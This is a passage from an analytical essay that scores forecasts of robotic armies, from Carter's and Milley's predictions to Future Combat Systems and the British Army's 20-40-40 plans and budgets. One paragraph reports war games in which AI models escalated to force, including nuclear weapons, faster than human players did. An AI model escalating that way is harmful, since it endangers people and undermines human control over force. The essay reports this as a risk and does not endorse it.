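Milley was making a case too. *Strategic Inflection Point* argues for faster modernisation and a new organisation to design the future force. When he gave his best-known forecast in July 2024, he had retired and had no budget to defend, but GE Aerospace, which makes military engines, sponsored the Axios event where he spoke. Schmidt disclosed in their essay that he had long invested in defence technology companies. None of this is evidence that Milley's guess was too high. More generally, officers who expect little change have no reason to offer a figure, and newspapers have little reason to print one,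 so the forecasts that reach the public are probably higher than the typical view among senior officers.

Carter's forecast depended on the ministry turning money into equipment, and its record in 2020 was poor. MPs reminded him in July that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, had found only five of 32 major programmes on course to deliver on time. An upgrade of the Warrior, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, had been running for more than a decade and had no date for entering service. Carter put much of the blame on annual budgets, which forced the ministry to defer projects to save money within the year. Mark Francois, a Conservative MP and former defence minister, agreed about the budgets but also blamed poor control of contractors and an army that kept changing its mind. If Francois was right, a multi-year budget settlement would not be enough on its own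 to deliver 30,000 robots.

Long-term funding has not been assured either. In a UK Parliament transcript, a committee chair tells Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, a later Chief of the Defence Staff, that defence spending was projected to be 2.68% of national income in 2030, when the former defence secretary had aimed for 3%.

Milley's forecast depends on reforms to American procurement that he was still calling for. In his 2023 article he names the Comanche helicopter, the Crusader howitzer and the Future Combat Systems programme as failures, and in their essay he and Schmidt complain about ten-year procurement cycles. A ten-year cycle starting when he spoke in July 2024 would end in July 2034, just as his forecast begins to fall due. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, said in Axios' *U.S. not ready for era of robotic, AI world wars* that the department was good at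 prototypes but had trouble "moving things into production at scale".

### Competition with China

Both men thought that rivals would leave their countries little choice but to adopt military robots. In December 2020 Milley said that the US military must fully embrace robotics and AI to stay superior to China, according to Agence France-Presse. He wrote in his 2023 article that China intends to surpass American military power in the western Pacific within a decade and worldwide by 2049. Carter argued in September 2020 that hostile states had studied how the West fights and had built missiles, drone swarms and electronic weapons to exploit its weaknesses. Milley and Schmidt wrote that one Chinese company, DJI, makes about 70% of the world's commercial drones. They also wrote that the Chinese military had created an AI commander for virtual war games, though China does not let AI systems make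 decisions in live situations.

Competition with China gives the United States reason to buy weapons that would help it win, but those may not be ground robots. The Chinese forces that worried Carter were ships, missiles, air defences, and space and cyber units. Milley and Schmidt expect Taiwan to rely on underwater drones and autonomous sea mines. Competition with China could therefore raise the robotic share of the whole US military, which is the share Milley forecast, while the army changed much less. For European armies, Russia is the more relevant rival on land.

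Scharre also questions how strong the competitive pressure is. He told Rodriguez that scholars reserve "arms race" for abnormally high military spending driven by rivalry, whereas Bloomberg had put AI at about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks the United States and China are competing to learn how to use the technology, and that armed forces tend to be cautious because they don't know what works until they fight. If he is right, armed forces would adopt robots more slowly in peacetime competition than in war.

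### Human control over the use of force

Milley wanted a person to approve the use of force, and he and Schmidt wrote that the United States must keep military AI "under human command". Axios reported that US policy requires a human to pull the trigger. Scharre, however, told Rodriguez that keeping humans "in the loop" is not official US policy, although senior officers often talk as if it were. Scharre is the better authority because he was a principal author of the original policy. Milley's position is therefore a preference, which a later commander or government could drop without changing an existing rule.

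Such a rule would limit what robots may decide but not how many an army can own. All of Carter's 30,000 could operate under it, and many would carry supplies and never fire a weapon. But the rule would make it harder to reduce the number of soldiers needed, because someone has to be available to approve each attack. The retired general David Petraeus told Axios that he expected humans to be "on the loop rather than in the loop", meaning that a person would authorise a machine to act on its programming instead of piloting it remotely. That would require fewer operators but leave more decisions to the machine.

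Competition could weaken human control as well. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if rivals used machines that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Milley thought people would have to confront the question of human oversight within about a decade, before most of the period his forecast covered. Formal human control can also involve little scrutiny in practice. Milley and Schmidt cite a report by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds authorising each strike recommended by an AI program called Lavender.

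### What level of AI did they expect?

None of the three officers assumed that AI would reach human level. Carter described lorries that follow a human driver and drones that fly alongside crewed Typhoons, and he repeatedly called people the armed forces' "adaptive edge". Carleton-Smith imagined soldiers commanding robots from armoured vehicles. Milley valued AI mainly because it would help commanders decide faster than the enemy. He and Schmidt expected it to map the battlefield from robots' sensors and predict where attacks would come.

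Milley came closest to assuming something stronger when he said, as Ceder reported, that AI systems could command and control the robots. In their essay, he and Schmidt imagine soldiers sipping coffee in their offices while an AI system manages "all kinds of robotic war machines". Managing a whole battle might well require very capable AI, but they give no date for this scenario and do not describe a system that could match people at most kinds of work.

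Milley and Schmidt warn that AI warfare could endanger humanity through escalation. They cite war games in which AI models turned to force, including nuclear weapons, more suddenly than human players did. They also recall the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a human officer recognised that a reported American missile attack was not real. They worry that in future nobody might check such a warning. They do not discuss AI systems that seek power for themselves.

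Carter's and Milley's forecasts could therefore come true with AI well below human level if armies bought enough machines and found people to run them. Neither man considered how AI that could do the work of human engineers might speed up the design and production of robots.

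## How did earlier predictions of robotic armies turn out?

Officials were predicting robotic armies long before Carter and Milley. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the army's new combat vehicles should have no crew by 2015, and in 2005 the Pentagon expected robots to be a major fighting force within ten years. The army missed both dates by a wide margin. This is a poor but short record, and much of it resulted from the collapse of a single programme.

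### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

Section 220 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106-398*, the defence authorisation act for the 2001 fiscal year, made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that by 2015 "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". It also set a goal that a third of the aircraft meant for strikes deep in enemy territory be unmanned by 2010. Congress set aside $100 million for demonstrations by the armed services and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. It also asked the services to estimate what their plans would cost through 2030.

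Later accounts made the goal sound bigger and stricter than it was. The New York Times article *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to Battle* (Weiner, 2005) reported that Congress had "ordered" a third of the military's ground vehicles to become robotic within a decade. But Congress allowed 15 years for ground vehicles and set no penalty for failure. It also counted only vehicles that the army would buy through one programme, Future Combat Systems (FCS), as "operational ground combat vehicles". The thousands of tanks and troop carriers the army already owned did not count, so a small new fleet could have met the goal without any change to the rest of the army.

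Congress accepted autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled vehicles, as long as troops could recover and reuse them. This requirement excludes single-use weapons. Carter and Milley did not say whether their forecasts counted such weapons.

Before the deadline, Heidi Shyu, the army's acquisition chief, conceded that the army would fall well short of even this modest version, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, although UGVs were useful for some jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs. The aircraft goal failed too. Congress had wanted at least 30 uncrewed strike aircraft that could get through working air defences, but in 2010 the Air Force had none in service.

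### Future Combat Systems

FCS was the army's attempt to replace much of its heavy equipment with a family of lighter crewed vehicles, UGVs, drones and sensors, linked by an electronic network. The army's chief of staff began the wider reform in October 1999, and the goal was to equip the first units in 2010, according to the US Army War College paper *What Happened to FCS?* (Bradford, 2011). The army wanted crewed vehicles of about 19 tons, light enough for a C-130 transport aircraft to carry. It accepted thinner armour in return, reasoning that crews who knew where the enemy was would avoid being hit.

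In 2005, Weiner put the cost at $127 billion and described a typical planned unit as having 2,245 soldiers and 151 robots. Robots would have made up only 6% of the combined number of soldiers and robots. But if all 151 robots were combat vehicles and the unit also had, hypothetically, 302 crewed combat vehicles, it would have met Congress's one-third goal exactly. A third of the vehicles is a much easier target than a third of the force, and Milley appears to have meant a third of the force.

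In his *Budget Press Briefing* on 6 April 2009, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, said he would recommend cancelling the vehicle part of FCS, then estimated at more than $87 billion. He argued that vehicles relying on information instead of armour did not reflect what the army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. The plan also had no role for the mine-resistant vehicles the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion on. He disliked the contract because its fees gave the government little leverage over costs, and he wanted more confidence that the technologies were mature.

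These complaints were mostly about crewed vehicles. Government Executive's *Defense chief to tap Army modernization funds for new vehicle program* (2009) reported that Gates cancelled eight types of them, and the trade journalist John Keller wrote that the army was restructuring what remained to emphasise UGVs, drones and communications. In theory, this should have made Congress's target easier to meet, because without any crewed FCS vehicles, a single uncrewed one would have made the fleet 100% robotic. Shyu's admission suggests that the army did not read the law so literally.

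The most ambitious part of the army's ground robot work was the Autonomous Navigation System, a package of sensors and software meant to let vehicles partly drive themselves over rough country. After 2009 the army planned to install it on a new unmanned ground vehicle for jobs such as countering roadside bombs, but it cancelled both the system and the vehicle in 2011. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), found that the contractor had finished almost all the hardware and most of the software, but not the software for the most advanced functions. The system could avoid obstacles and follow a leading vehicle over varied ground, but it had not reached independent testing.

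A team of robotics experts compared the system with six military and commercial alternatives for the army. They concluded that it offered nothing unique in basic navigation, although it had worked off-road, unlike some of the alternatives. The team had no time for field trials and did not rely on test data, so it based its judgement on members' prior knowledge and earlier demonstrations of some of the systems. GAO also found that the Pentagon had never formally agreed that the army needed such a vehicle. Cancelling the two projects freed about $2.5 billion of planned funding for 2013 to 2017.

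The crewed vehicles and the robots in the army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) programme failed for different reasons. Roadside bombs exposed the weakness of lightly armoured vehicles, whereas the self-driving unmanned ground vehicle was partly working when the army gave it up for lack of an agreed purpose. A RAND study of FCS, quoted in Defense News' *30 Years*, found signs that the army lacked "a clear grasp of which technologies were feasible" and which were necessary. The programme also had no mechanism for regularly re-examining its main assumptions.

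### "A major fighting force" within a decade

Weiner's February 2005 article contains the boldest forecasts of the period. Weiner reported that the Pentagon predicted robots would be "a major fighting force" in less than a decade, "hunting and killing enemies in combat". Those phrases are the newspaper's wording, and Weiner named no document as the source of the prediction. But the article quotes Gordon Johnson, who led robotics work at the US Joint Forces Command, directly as saying, "By 2015, we think we can do many infantry missions." Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory expected convoys of robots to be able to find their way through deep woods or dense cities within ten years.

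Doubt was reasonable at the time. In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles had set off on a 142-mile race across the Mojave Desert for a $1 million Pentagon prize, and all had crashed or broken down within four hours. Robert Finkelstein, the president of a robotics company and a supporter of the work, was telling the Pentagon that a robot able to look, think and fight like a soldier might take until 2035. The technology then improved quickly. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar desert course. By 2011, the army's navigation system could do part of what Shoemaker had described.

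The number of robots grew quickly as well. An army official quoted in The Vindicator's *Robots take on warrior roles* counted 150 "combat robots" in 2004 and 2,400 at the end of 2005, with 4,000 expected a year later. Even 4,000 robots would have been under 1% of an army that was growing towards 547,000 soldiers in 2009. Many of the robots were for finding and disposing of bombs, and in December 2020 Milley was still giving bomb disposal as his example of how the armed forces used robots. By any ordinary meaning of "major fighting force", the Pentagon's prediction had failed.

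In May 2018 Bryan McVeigh, the army's project manager for force protection, told Fortune (2018) that he had "no doubt there will be robots in every Army formation" within five years. He had some basis for confidence, since the army had issued 800 robots in the previous 18 months. But a formation can be a platoon of a few dozen soldiers or a division of more than 10,000, and nobody can score the forecast without knowing which he meant. Every division may well have had a robot when he spoke, while putting one in every platoon by 2023 would have required a far larger programme.

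### General Cone's smaller brigade

General Robert Cone's remarks are the closest American precedent for Carter's figure of a quarter, though Cone did not make a forecast. He was speaking at an army aviation symposium in Arlington, Virginia, on 15 January 2014, when automatic budget cuts were already forcing the army to shrink. According to the Defense News report quoted in Roll Call's *U.S. Military to Replace Soldiers with Robots?*, he said the army was "considering the feasibility" of cutting the brigade combat team from roughly 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 in the coming years and using robots and other uncrewed machines to make up the difference.

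Cone's own words were more tentative than that summary. Madrigal quotes him as having "clear guidance to think about what if" robots could do some manoeuvre-related tasks. Cone also said that the army had put so much into protecting its troops that "we've also lost a lot in lethality". Madrigal took this to mean that robots would take over some of the protective work, leaving each brigade with more firepower for its size.

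Press reports turned Cone's remarks into a prediction that robots would replace a quarter of US combat soldiers by 2030. The fraction follows from his numbers (1,000 of 4,000 posts), but the year 2030 appears in neither his quoted remarks nor the Defense News summary. The reports also extended a study of one type of brigade to combat soldiers in general. Cone had described a question that his staff were examining, so it would be unfair to count his remarks as a failed forecast, whatever American brigades look like in 2030.

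The episode resembles Carter's interview in 2020. In both cases a senior officer under budget pressure raised the possibility of having fewer soldiers, with robots making up the difference, and the press left out the conditions. The main difference is that Carter gave his own view of what might happen, although he hedged it heavily.

### Ryan's forecast for the middle of the century

Some forecasters expected too much too soon, but Mick Ryan, an Australian general who has since retired, underestimated the pace of change by his own account. In a 2018 report on human-machine teams for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research organisation, he predicted that by the middle of the century "ground forces will employ tens of thousands of robots". He called this and the use of AI to inform commanders "a near certainty". Ryan (2026) revisited the passage in *Robotic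 Ground Combat and Future War* in October 2026 and concluded that things had changed "even faster than I anticipated". He attributes most of the acceleration to the war in Ukraine.

Ryan is probably right that his forecast has come true early. Ukraine's ground robots carried out 25,000 missions in August 2026 alone, and even if each machine lasted 15 missions, that pace would use up 20,000 a year. But he was judging his own forecast, and it was easy to meet. He did not limit it to one army, and tens of thousands of robots would be a tiny share of the world's ground forces, which have millions of soldiers. Carter imagined 30,000 robots in the British Army alone by the 2030s.

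Ryan's experience, however, shows that forecasts do not all err in the same direction. In 2018 he worried that Western armies were doing too little with ground robots, yet he allowed more than 30 years for a change that a large war produced in about eight.

### Forecasts of technology have done better

The most systematic evidence on military forecasts looks much more favourable. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020. The predictions came from five sets of writings published between 1991 and 2000, including an army study, a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists independently scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), skipping subjects outside their expertise. Where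 they disagreed, the study used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors, networks and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for physical things such as weapons, armour and vehicles. If predictions that were at least half true count as correct, 36 of the 38 information predictions and 30 of the 43 physical ones were correct. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. A forecast of robotic ground forces depends on both the more predictable software and the less predictable machines that must carry it across difficult ground.

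Two of the predictions were about ground robots, and most assessors rated each one entirely true. Six of eight did so for the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew, and seven of nine for the prediction that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. These ratings do not mean that armies had replaced crewed tanks or human scouts in significant numbers.

Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if a finished system had passed its tests, a company offered it for sale, or any technologically developed country was using it, even experimentally. They ignored how many an army had bought, because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment in quantity. This is a sensible way to judge research, but it can't test a forecast like Milley's. One working crewless tank anywhere in the world would have been enough for a prediction to count as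 fully correct, while making a third of the US military robotic would require hundreds of thousands of robots.

Some other choices probably raised the score. The study left out predictions that were too vague to assess and sources with too little technical detail. It also removed caveats, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became a statement that the technology would exist. This made the predictions easier to score, but it judged cautious forecasters on somewhat stronger claims than they had made. The assessors worked for the army whose field they were judging, and they gave their scores about two years before the 2020 deadline. The study also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which Kott and Perconti themselves consider a serious gap.

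A review of earlier research shows that the success rate of forecasts depends heavily on how success is defined. In a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 years or more ahead succeeded, compared with 38% to 39% of shorter-range forecasts. The study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For a 15-year forecast, that margin is four and a half years. The goal Congress set in 2000 would therefore have had until around 2020, and it would still have failed.

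TechCast, an annual forecasting project, is a closer comparison to forecasts of robotic shares because it predicts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its ten-year forecasts missed by an average of only one to three years. But TechCast covers technologies that spread through markets where millions of customers make separate decisions, whereas an army is a single buyer whose adoption can fall back to zero if a programme is cancelled.

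### What base rate does the record support?

A reasonable starting point for judging a new forecast is the base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true. The table lists the forecasts and targets described above. A base rate is hard to calculate from them because very few both predict how much of a force will be robotic and have a date that has passed.

| Source and date | Forecast or target | Due | Outcome |
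|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, from 1999 | First units equipped with FCS | 2010 | Missed |
| U.S. Congress, 2000 | A third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed | 2010 | Missed |
| U.S. Congress, 2000 | A third of FCS ground combat vehicles uncrewed | 2015 | Missed |
| Pentagon, as reported by Weiner, 2005 | Robots a major fighting force | By 2015 | Missed |
| Johnson, 2005 | Robots able to do many infantry missions | 2015 | Missed |
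| Cone, 2014 | Study of a brigade with 3,000 soldiers instead of 4,000 | None (2030 in press reports) | Not a forecast |
| McVeigh, 2018 | Robots in every army formation | 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Ryan, 2018 | Tens of thousands of robots in ground forces | About 2050 | Probably met early |

Johnson's forecast is best counted as part of the Pentagon's, since both come from the same article. Excluding the aircraft goal as well leaves three dated expectations for ground forces, and the army met none of them. Three cases are too few to conclude that such forecasts never come true. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With s successes in n cases, the estimated chance of success is (s + 1) / (n + 2), so no successes in three cases gives 1/5, or 20%.

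Even three cases may be too many, because they were not independent. Congress defined its goal by reference to FCS, and the Pentagon's hopes in 2005 rested heavily on the same programme. If all three count as one failure, the estimate rises to 33%. Adding Ryan's forecast as a success makes it 50%, though he predicted a number of robots and not a share, which is easier to get right. The same few events thus give estimates from 20% to 50%, so they support only a rough conclusion. Fye's 14% comes from a much larger sample, but mostly of other kinds of technology. Given these figures, a forecast of a large robotic share is more likely than not to miss its date. About one in four seems a fair starting estimate of the chance that it will be met on time, with a wide margin on either side.

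The record may also look worse than it was because people retell failed predictions of robot soldiers for years, while forecasts that came true soon seem obvious. In the speech in which he cancelled the FCS vehicles, Gates also planned for 50 continuous patrols by Predator-class drones by the 2011 fiscal year, an increase of 62%. The Air Force achieved this on time, but hardly anyone now cites it as a successful forecast about military robots. It was an easier case, since it was funded and looked only two years ahead. Many bad forecasts must also have been forgotten because nobody important made them, which would make the record look better than it was. It is unclear whether Russia missed its goal of 30% robotic equipment by 2025, because the second-hand wording does not make clear what the 30% measured.

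Carter's and Milley's forecasts could turn out either worse or better than earlier ones. Congress had a law, a named programme and money for demonstrations and still missed its target, while neither general's figure had a programme behind it. But both generals based their forecasts on much more advanced technology, and Milley could also see robots being used in a large war. War has both helped and hindered the adoption of robots. The Iraq war brought a rush of bomb-disposal robots, but it also contributed to the cancellation of vehicles that the army had designed for a different kind of fighting. Ukraine has gone from experiments to mass use in a few years. A base rate drawn mainly from long-range American plans is therefore probably too low for an army fighting for survival, and a better guide to Britain and the United States, which can still postpone adopting robots.

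## How is the British prediction faring?

By late 2026 the British Army had issued about 10,000 small drones to its soldiers, but it was still testing small numbers of UGVs for combat and supply. Carter's guess of 30,000 robots in the 2030s could come true if aerial drones count towards the total, but looks unlikely if only UGVs do. Carter also pictured an army with far fewer people, whereas the government now plans to recruit more.

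### The 2022 plan and its first deadline

The British Army's approach to robotics, published in 2022 after Carter had left office, is the nearest thing to a timetable for his forecast. It has three steps: a light brigade with added robots by 2025, brigades designed around robots by 2030, and robots at every level of a division by 2035. A battlefield data network would link the robots of the 2025 brigade. The 2030 brigades would also have a new generation of medium-weight vehicles and be able to fight while widely spread out. The robots would start with resupply, then take on reconnaissance, and later support artillery and other weapons.

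The army called these steps "aspirations", and none specifies a number of robots. The 2025 brigade was also partly an experiment, meant to guide spending on the brigades of 2030.

The army probably met the 2025 step only for aerial drones, if at all. In September 2025 an MP asked what progress the Ministry of Defence had made on UGVs for combat support. The minister's written reply, Pollard's *Uncrewed Systems* (2025), gave no numbers and withheld details because the projects were still in their "Concept Phase". The army is therefore unlikely to have equipped a brigade with UGVs by the end of that year.

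Aerial drones were further along. General Sir Roly Walker, the current head of the army, said in a January 2026 speech that front-line formations had received thousands of small piloted drones (British Army, *International Armoured Vehicle Conference 2026*, 2026). Units exercising in Kenya in 2025 had switched off their simulated surveillance and strike systems because they had enough real ones. A light brigade with plenty of aerial drones would arguably satisfy the 2022 wording, which was not limited to ground robots.

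Carleton-Smith's hope that human-machine teams would be commonplace by 2025 fares worse. In December 2025, Pollard told Parliament that the ministry had received just over 1,500 uncrewed systems in the previous year (*Unmanned Air Systems*, 2025). Even if all of them had gone to the army, that would have been about one for every 70 of its people.

The 2030 step depends on a brigade designed around crewed vehicles and robots working together, and the crewed vehicles are late. In January 2026 Walker acknowledged delays to Boxer, a wheeled armoured vehicle, and an investigation into Ajax, a tracked reconnaissance vehicle, after events on an exercise.

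### What 20-40-40 measures

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 gave the army a new way to describe its robotic future. Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, wrote it with the foreign policy expert Fiona Hill and the retired general Sir Richard Barrons, and the government accepted all 62 recommendations. Earlier reviews set out a fixed design for the forces and a delivery date, whereas this one called for constant innovation (House of Lords Library, 2026). The reviewers still expected uncrewed systems in "high numbers" within five years, but the dated steps of 2022 now matter less than the mix known as 20-40-40.

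Forces News' *What is 20-40-40?* describes the 20% as survivable platforms, meaning armoured vehicles, helicopters and infantry on foot. The first 40% is made up of uncrewed machines that fly, drive or float, carrying sensors or weapons. The army wants them back after a mission but can accept losing them, so it calls them "attritable". The other 40% is made up of systems used up in action, such as exploding drones.

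Accounts differ on what the last group includes. The Forces News explainer describes it as largely autonomous single-use systems. But Forces News' *Army completes first phase of land drone swarm project* (2026) includes rockets, shells and missiles, and so does the government's investment plan. Under that broader definition, the army could fill much of the final 40% with artillery shells, which are not robots.

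Sources also differ on what the percentages are shares of. *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation* (Fiorenza, 2025) describes a mix of platforms, while the Forces News report on swarms describes a mix of the force. Walker (2025), in *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025*, described the percentages as shares of lethality, the army's ability to destroy an enemy while protecting itself. He added, "That does not mean I want 1/5th the number of crewed platforms." He wanted each crewed platform to become five times more lethal, survivable and sustainable.

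Walker's example was a pair of attack helicopters carrying enough weapons to destroy 16 targets from 16 km away. Buying two more helicopters would raise that to 32 targets. For the same money, he said, the army could add reusable drones and single-use weapons to the original pair and destroy more than 200 targets from over 50 km. The helicopters' weapons would then account for at most 8% of the targets destroyed, below the 20% he was aiming for, even though both helicopters would still have crews.

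The same holds if one counts platforms. Suppose a unit has ten tanks with four crew members each, and the army gives it 20 reusable UGVs and 20 single-use drones. Now 80% of its platforms are uncrewed, but all 40 soldiers keep their posts. Without the single-use drones, robots make up a third of the unit if soldiers and robots are counted together (20 out of 60). The unit might also need more people. The UK Government described a trial on Salisbury Plain in which one operator in a crewed vehicle commanded two UGVs and a drone. At that ratio of three machines per operator, the 20 UGVs would need seven operators.

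A target for shares of lethality is hard to check. The House of Lords Library quotes Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research organisation, who asked what the review's headline aim of a tenfold increase in the army's lethality means. Without an agreed measure of lethality, nobody outside the army can tell whether 20% of it comes from crewed platforms. The reviewers rejected the obvious alternative, counting people and platforms, as "outdated and inadequate". That may be sensible advice for designing an army, but it makes a forecast like Carter's harder to test.

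Walker's spending target is easier to check. In 2025 he said that nearly all the army's equipment budget went on crewed platforms, and that he wanted half to go on the survivable 20% and half on everything else. In June 2026 he repeated the aim for capital spending in *Chief of the General Staff* (Walker, 2026). He said that the shift had begun and that "by 2030, it needs to be unmistakable", but did not say what share would count as unmistakable. The half for everything else would cover munitions as well as robots.

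### Thousands of drones, but no published count of UGVs

Walker gave the best evidence of progress in the same June speech. He said the army had spent £300 million in six months on reusable and single-use systems, and that soldiers now had 10,000 small drones. The UK Defence Journal (2026) reported that the army had fielded all 10,000 in those six months, although Walker's wording could also mean the total in service. He said the equipment had been delivered, not just ordered, and that thousands of autonomous systems were "flowing into units". He did not say how many of those were UGVs.

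Ministers' figures also show a rapid increase. The Ministry of Defence received more than 8,000 uncrewed systems for all the armed forces between July 2024 and April 2026, according to *Uncrewed Systems* (Pollard, 2026). If the army alone had 10,000 small drones two months later, and both men counted the same kinds of machine, deliveries must have been accelerating. Over a similar period Britain gave Ukraine more than ten times as many, about 95,000 by December 2025. The ministry had spent about £450 million on drones for its own forces, but more than £300 million of that had gone on research and development.

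Neither Walker nor Pollard gave a separate number for UGVs, in service or on order. Pollard refused to break down the 8,000 by type, on the grounds that an adversary could piece together a picture of British capability. The true number is above zero, since the army has used bomb-disposal robots since the 1970s. For newer roles such as carrying supplies, finding targets and fighting, the public evidence is of trials:

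- Soldiers tested UGVs alongside aerial drones on a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research arm, has tested self-driving resupply vehicles under Project Theseus.
- In April 2026 the army and the laboratory finished the first phase of research on land drone swarms, groups of machines that share information and take orders together. Forces News reports that it produced a software testbed, which the army is using for experiments.
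- In November 2026 Singsit (2026), in *ARX Robotics links UGV to British Army’s ASGARD targeting network*, reported the maker's announcement that it had connected a UGV to that network during an exercise in Kenya. ASGARD links sensors, software and weapons so that the army can find and strike targets faster.

These are advances since 2020, but one vehicle joining a network is far short of thousands in service. The swarm project was prominent in the review. In his foreword, the defence secretary, John Healey, promised an army made ten times more lethal by several technologies, the last of which was "land drone swarms". A year later, the investment plan repeats the sentence almost word for word but replaces the swarms with UGVs and aerial systems.

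Walker's most ambitious statement about UGVs, also made in June 2026, was that in future no crewed ground vehicle should deploy "without a supporting array of UGVs". The Forces News explainer broadened this to every crewed platform, which would include helicopters. Walker acknowledged that only Ukraine and Russia had truly learned to fight this way, but said Britain and its allies could be "a close second".

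Taken literally, the rule could require a fleet the size of Carter's. If an array is three UGVs, the 600 or so Boxers in the first batch would need 1,800. The armed forces also want to replace more than 13,000 light vehicles, mostly ageing Land Rovers and Pinzgauers, and three UGVs for each would come to more than 39,000. The real requirement would be much smaller, because only some vehicles deploy at any one time and several could share an array. Walker set no date, and he was giving his view of what should happen, not ordering equipment.

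### £150 million for UGVs

The defence secretary, Dan Jarvis, confirmed funding for UGVs in a speech on 23 June 2026 (Rozouvan, *UK plans to invest in UGVs in context of Ukraine experience*, 2026). A week later, *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Government, 2026) put the sum at £150 million over the financial years 2026/27 to 2029/30. The money is to begin "rapid development and production" of heavy UGVs, which will carry various payloads, and medium UGVs, which will directly support troops in close combat. A separate UK Government announcement describes this as a new programme that will use British industry and also pay for the equipment the vehicles carry.

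The plan allots £19.2 billion to land forces over those four years. The table compares the main robotic programmes with the largest crewed ones.

| Planned land spending, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Amount | Share of £19.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3 armoured vehicles | £4.4 billion | 23% |
| Chinook, Apache and New Medium helicopters | £3.5 billion | 18% |
| Project CORVUS surveillance drones and related reconnaissance | £450 million | 2.3% |
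| Cheap expendable autonomous systems and weapons | £400 million | 2.1% |
| Project NYX armed drones to fly with Apaches | £220 million | 1.1% |
| UGVs | £150 million | 0.8% |

The army will therefore spend about £29 on its three main armoured vehicles for every £1 on UGVs, so little of the shift away from crewed platforms will reach UGVs before 2030. The four robotic lines together come to £1.22 billion, or 6% of the £19.2 billion total. Walker could still meet his spending target, because the £19.2 billion includes more than capital purchases, and most missiles and ammunition, which count towards the other half of his target, have a separate budget of £11.1 billion shared by all the armed forces.

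If all the £150 million went on production, UGVs would have to cost £5,000 each for it to buy 30,000, which is less than Ukraine pays for its simple ones. Some of the money will go on development, and a heavy UGV built to British standards will cost many times more. At an illustrative £100,000 each, the whole sum would buy 1,500.

The outlook after 2030 is more favourable but much vaguer. The government plans to invest at least £36 billion in new land equipment between 2030 and 2035, and expects uncrewed systems to become "ubiquitous" on the ground and in the air, arranged around crewed platforms. This expectation is close to the 2035 step in the army's 2022 approach. The government has left some of the money for those years unallocated so that it can respond to new technology. It could therefore place a large order for UGVs, but it has not committed to one.

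These sums are only indicative, and under the plan the ministry may defer, change or cancel programmes. Breaking Defense (2026) said the plan could face its first test within weeks, as Andy Burnham prepared to become prime minister. The House of Lords Library noted that the government was still due to explain in the 2026 budget how it would fund £4.7 billion of the £15 billion it had added to defence spending. The first annual progress report, due by July 2027, should show whether the UGV money has led to contracts.

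### The army and its critics

The army's critics mainly complain that the government has not paid for 20-40-40, and few object to the plan itself. Barrons, who helped write the review, told Forces News in *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative* that the army had a "great narrative" and knew what to do. But he said it had "the money roughly for about the first 20%", meaning the crewed platforms, and needed perhaps £500 million a year more to move faster.

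Barrons spoke before the investment plan was published. In its foreword, Jarvis promised £1.6 billion of new investment in army drones and ASGARD over four years, an average of £400 million a year. If all of that is additional to the budget Barrons had in mind, it meets most of his request. But £370 million is for ASGARD, which is mainly a network, and less than a tenth of the £1.6 billion is for UGVs. The plan therefore addresses Barrons's criticism better for aerial drones than for ground robots.

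Paul Cornish, a professor of strategic studies and former tank officer, also supports the army's plan. In *Putting the British Army Back on its Feet*, Cornish (2026) calls it clear and coherent and says there is no cheaper version to fall back on. He sees 20-40-40 as a bridge between old and new equipment. He worries that procurement delays, poor public finances or a crisis elsewhere will lead ministers to put off the costly parts. He has reason to worry, since Jarvis wrote that 47 of the 49 major defence projects his government inherited were late or over budget.

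Cornish also argues on military grounds against expecting robots to take over quickly. Successful weapons provoke countermeasures, and he points out that defences against drones are already emerging. He thinks armies should understand innovation "without being seduced by it", and expects technology to multiply the effect of a smaller force, not replace troops altogether. This is a stronger objection to simply swapping soldiers for machines than to buying large numbers of cheap machines and updating them often, which is what Walker says he is doing.

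Walker agrees with Cornish that crewed vehicles are needed. In January he told the armoured vehicle industry that most soldiers would still drive to battle and fight from their vehicles. He did not want excitement about drones to distract from getting the crewed 20% into service. That is reasonable, but if costs rise on the large Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3 programmes, a £150 million robot programme with no fleet in service would be easy to cut.

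### Count share and replaced posts

The army had 108,780 people on 1 July 2026. Cornish's rounded breakdown for mid-2026 is 74,000 regulars, 4,000 Gurkhas, 26,000 volunteer reservists and 5,000 others. If all 10,000 small drones count as robots, they make up about 8% of the force. Some of these drones are probably single-use, so 8% is an upper estimate for reusable ones. The UGV share is unknown but must be very small, because even 1,000 UGVs would make up only 0.9%.

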